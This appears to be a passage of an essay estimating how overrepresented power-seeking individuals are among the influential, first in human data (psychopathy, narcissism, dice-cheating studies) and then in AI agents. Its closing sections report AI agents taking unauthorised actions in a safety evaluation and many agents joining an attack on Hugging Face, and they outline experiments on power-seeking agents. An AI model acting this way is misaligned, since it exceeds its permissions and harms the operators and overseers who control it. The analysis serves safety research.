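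People in the top 1% for the trait are therefore about 1.6 times as common among the most influential 1% as in the population. If those 100 influential people held all the influence in equal parts, the influence ratio would also be about 1.6. A group that makes up 1% of the population needs a ratio of 99 to hold half of the influence. The correlation would have to be about 0.88 for people with the trait to make up half of the most influential 1%.

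Other measures give different figures. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a community survey of 3,387 people, found that psychopathy scores had a correlation of 0.13 with the number of leadership positions people had held, but −0.06 with income. The table shows the same calculation for these results and for extraversion, which has one of the highest correlations with becoming a leader in Amari's list.

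| Trait and measure of influence | Correlation | How overrepresented the trait's top 1% are in the top 1% for influence |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic tendencies and becoming a leader, pooled | 0.07 | 1.6 times |
| The same, at the upper end of the range across settings | 0.19 | 3.2 times |
| Psychopathy score and leadership positions held | 0.13 | 2.3 times |
| Psychopathy score and income | −0.06 | 0.6 times |
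| Extraversion and becoming a leader | 0.33 | 6.4 times |

Even extraversion gives a figure far below 99. In the community survey, the same people are overrepresented by one measure and underrepresented by the other, so the result depends heavily on the choice of measure.

Real influence is much more unequal than a bell curve implies, but that alone doesn't much change the share held by people who score highest on the trait. Suppose the logarithm of influence follows a bell curve and the most influential 1% of people hold 75% of all influence. The standard deviation of the logarithm is then 3. With a correlation of 0.07 between the trait and the logarithm of influence, weighting people by their influence raises the average trait score by 0.07 × 3, or 0.21 standard deviations. The 1% of people who score highest on the trait then hold about 1.7% of all influence.

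But a correlation of 0.07 is also compatible with a very large influence share. Suppose 200 of 20,000 people have some trait. One of the 200 holds half of all the influence, and the other 19,999 people divide the rest equally. The correlation between the trait and influence is again 0.07, but people with the trait hold just over half of the influence. Here a single person accounts for nearly the whole correlation. A survey of a few thousand employees would probably miss that person. If it only counted leadership positions, it would also miss the difference in power between the head of a small office and the head of a government, because each holds one position.

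Given the pooled figure, ordinary promotion is unlikely to give people with psychopathic tendencies close to half of all influence, but the figure is much weaker evidence about dictators and billionaires.

### Reasons to distrust the figure

The calculation extrapolates to the extreme end of the trait, where the studies have the least data. Landay and colleagues found that the relationship between psychopathic tendencies and all three leadership outcomes was slightly but consistently curved. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may be most effective with a moderate level of these tendencies. Leaders who lack boldness can find it hard to make difficult decisions, while those who are too reckless and nasty produce fear instead of good work. If becoming a leader follows a similar pattern, people in the top 1% for the trait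 might be less overrepresented among leaders than the straight-line calculation implies.

The result also depends on how leadership is measured. According to *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, the meta-analysis found a link with some indicators, such as the number of leadership positions people had held, but not with others, such as whether their peers saw them as informal leaders. This may be because ruthless people are better at getting appointed than at winning over colleagues, or because some of them exaggerate their careers.

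Amari warns that when the same people supply both measures, the correlation between them can be too high. Random errors in either measure tend to make it too low. Amari also points out that these correlations don't establish causes. Boldness might help someone become a manager, being a manager might make someone bolder, or a third factor might cause both.

This last problem matters less for estimating the influence share, which depends only on whether the trait and influence are correlated now, whatever the reason. But the reason matters for predicting the share in a different population, such as AI agents, or for reducing it by changing how leaders are chosen.

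A small advantage could also build up over a career. If people with a trait were 1.6 times as likely as others to win each promotion, they would be about 110 times as likely to reach the top after ten promotions. A 1% minority with the trait would then hold about half of the top jobs. This assumes the advantage is equally large at every level, but there is some evidence that such advantages can fade.

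### Narcissists and schemers

That evidence comes from studies of narcissism. *Dark Personalities in the Workplace* (Schyns, Braun and Wisse, 2019) describes research in which groups of strangers tended to see narcissists as leaders. As the members got to know one another, this tendency weakened and eventually reversed. This suggests that narcissists are better at gaining influence among strangers than at keeping it once people know them.

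*Narcissism and Leadership*, a meta-analysis, also found that narcissists were more likely to become leaders but were no more effective as leaders. It concluded that extraversion can explain their advantage in becoming leaders. People who choose outgoing leaders will therefore get some extra narcissists without looking for them.

Some of the studies in Amari's list look at people who already run companies, so they come closer to measuring how much influence a leader has. Across 30 samples, the correlation between a chief executive's narcissism and firm size was 0.08. The correlation with also chairing the board was 0.09. Both are about as small as the correlation for psychopathic tendencies, and we can't tell from them whether narcissists build larger firms or are more often appointed to run them.

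Schyns and colleagues also report that narcissistic chief executives make more and larger acquisitions, and that their companies' results are more extreme and fluctuate more. A trait can therefore make very good and very bad outcomes more common while hardly changing the average. If so, people with the trait might be more common among both the most powerful and the ruined than a weak correlation suggests.

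Neither trait is a very good stand-in for power-seeking. Schyns and colleagues describe people with psychopathic tendencies as impulsive and focused on short-term goals, which is nearly the opposite of a system that waits years for a chance to gain power. Machiavellianism seems closer, because it involves strategic manipulation, indifference to morality and, in some definitions, a desire for status and control. There is little direct evidence about whether Machiavellian people become leaders. In a 1978 experiment that Schyns and colleagues cite, groups were most likely to choose leaders with medium levels of the trait, but a 2016 study found that higher levels predicted getting a leadership position.

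Another study they cite, of 225 work teams, found that Machiavellian leaders were more abusive towards their teams, but only when the leaders thought their position gave them a lot of power. The same people might have shown little sign of this behaviour in junior jobs.

Even if Davidson is right that people who would seize power tend to have these dark traits, the studies don't show how many people with the traits would try to, or how many of those would succeed.

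### Dishonest students and government jobs

A manipulative person can lie on a personality questionnaire. Two groups of economists instead gave students a chance to cheat for money and compared their behaviour with the careers they wanted. The results in India were the opposite of those in Denmark.

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2017) found that students in India who cheated were more likely to want government jobs. According to a 2014 draft of the paper, Hanna and Wang tested 669 final-year students from seven universities in Bangalore. Each student rolled a die 42 times and reported the results, earning more money for higher numbers. Nobody else saw the rolls, so the researchers couldn't prove that any particular student had lied, but they could calculate how unlikely each student's total was. About 34% of students reported totals that an honest person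 would exceed only 1% of the time.

Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job. To test whether the dice game predicted misconduct at work, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance another study had recorded through random checks over two years. Nurses who reported totals above the median were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent.

The pattern is statistically interesting, but the ratio is small. If half of all students were cheats, and cheats were 1.063 times as likely as others to end up in government, they would make up about 51.5% of officials instead of 50%. The nurses, who already had government jobs, also cheated much less than the students, with only about 9% reporting totals in the suspicious range. The nurses differed from the students in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the finding, but it is a reason not to assume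 that Indian officials are more dishonest than other people.

*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that honest students in Denmark were more likely to want public-sector jobs. The participants, who studied law, economics or political science at the University of Copenhagen, won money by guessing die rolls, but they reported each guess only after seeing the result. Barfort and colleagues estimated that 14–17% of them hardly cheated and 17–23% cheated practically every time. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 10 percentage points less than the others.

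The two countries differ in what a government career offers. Hanna and Wang suggest that in India, government jobs may attract dishonest people because they offer more opportunities for corruption than private jobs do. Denmark is consistently ranked among the least corrupt countries, and its public sector pays relatively badly. Barfort and colleagues found that dishonest students there cared more about pay and preferred the private sector. Students who gave more away in an experiment were more honest and keener on public service. Accounting for generosity and concern about pay reduced the link between honesty and wanting a public job by 30%. When students chose between jobs at various hypothetical salaries, higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest ones.

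So a company or government can change which people it attracts without being able to tell who is honest. But the same policy may not always help. People often propose raising pay to reduce corruption, but in Denmark higher pay would apparently attract more dishonest applicants.

The Danish result also doesn't show that dishonest people have less influence overall. Those who avoid government may go into finance, law firms or lobbying organisations, which employ many graduates of the same courses. Their influence ratio could be below 1 in the civil service and above 1 in business. To find the ratio for the whole country, we would have to decide how much influence a banker has compared with a senior official.

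Both studies measured which jobs students wanted, not which jobs they got. An applicant has to be hired, and then promoted several times, before having much influence. In India, the main obstacle is an examination, and Hanna and Wang found that choosing the most able applicants would not change the average tendency to cheat. A test of ability may therefore have no effect on dishonesty unless ability and dishonesty are related.

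Asking directly about corruption didn't work well either. In Hanna and Wang's study, the nurses' answers to questions about bribery and success at work predicted neither their absences nor their dice scores. Hanna and Wang suspect that people can easily give the answers they think an employer wants. A test of AI systems might have the same problem if its purpose is obvious.

### Counts of misconduct by AI agents

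We can't simply apply the human figures to AI, because a company can run 600 copies of one model at once, while a ruthless manager can't work in 600 offices. The influence ratio for AI models will depend heavily on which models companies choose to copy and what they allow the copies to do, which we can't learn from studies of human careers.

Evaluators have started to report how often AI agents take unauthorised actions. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs with safeguards switched off. One model took 17 of the 19 actions.

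About 8% of the runs therefore included an unsanctioned action. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 14%. But this average probably doesn't describe any of the models well. All but two of the unsanctioned actions came from one model, so if each run used a single model, that model accounted for at least eight of the ten runs with an unsanctioned action. If it had, for example, 20 of the 122 runs, at least 40% of its runs would have included an unsanctioned action, compared with at most 2% of the other models' runs.

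One model's 89% share of the actions measures how much of the misconduct it committed, not how much influence it gained. A model could take 17 unsanctioned actions and achieve nothing, while another gains lasting control of a company's servers with a single action. The count is also weak evidence of how the models would behave with safeguards on, or with a better chance of gaining something valuable.

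About 58% of the AI agents on the message board took part in the Hugging Face attack, so harmful behaviour does not always come from a tiny minority of agents.

However, 58% is not an estimate of how many AI agents in general would join an attack, because the 1,200 agents could communicate with one another and one agent's decision could affect hundreds of others. If one agent had persuaded 699 others to join, for example, the result would reflect its persuasiveness and their willingness to be led more than what each would have chosen alone. The agents were also working in the same unusual circumstances, and we would need to see many separate groups to know how often this happens.

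We also can't infer what the agents wanted from how many joined. An agent might join an attack because it thinks this will help with its assigned task, because other agents asked it to, or because it values access to more computers for its own sake. These motives would lead to different behaviour once the task was over. For example, an agent that only wanted to finish the task would have no reason to keep its access.

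The count also doesn't measure influence. If a few agents planned the attack and the rest carried out small tasks for them, those few might have had most of the influence over it. Any influence the agents had over Hugging Face's systems would last only as long as they kept their access.

### Measuring both things at once

No published study appears to have measured the goals of a population of AI agents and then recorded how much influence each agent gained. Calculating an influence ratio requires both measurements.

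Records of how agents behave together could provide half of the data needed. Researchers could measure how much attention each agent receives on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, or how much money each receives in a simulated market. They would probably find large inequalities, but inequality alone doesn't mean that power-seeking agents receive more. Researchers would also have to identify the power-seeking agents before the competition started, because if they used success as a sign of power-seeking, they would find a high ratio whatever the truth was.

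A direct test might use agents built on many separately trained models. Researchers would first give each agent believable opportunities to gain power against its operator's wishes, with varying chances of success. They would then let the agents earn money and ask for permissions in a shared environment, and record what each one controlled at the end. Repeating the test under different rules would show whether the ratio changes as much as it seems to between India and Denmark.

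Such a study would have to be large. Suppose it included 1,000 agents, of which 10 were power-seeking, and each of those 10 had a 20% chance of becoming influential, compared with 0.5% for each of the others. The true ratio between these chances would be 40, but there is about an 11% chance that none of the 10 would become influential, and the researchers would then report a ratio of zero. With 100 power-seeking agents, they could expect about 20 to become influential, and their estimate would be much more reliable.

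Researchers could get those 100 more easily by training or instructing agents to seek power. This would show whether power-seeking helps an agent succeed under the rules of the test, but not how common such agents are. Agents told to seek power might also do so less skilfully, or less secretly, than agents that developed that goal through ordinary training.
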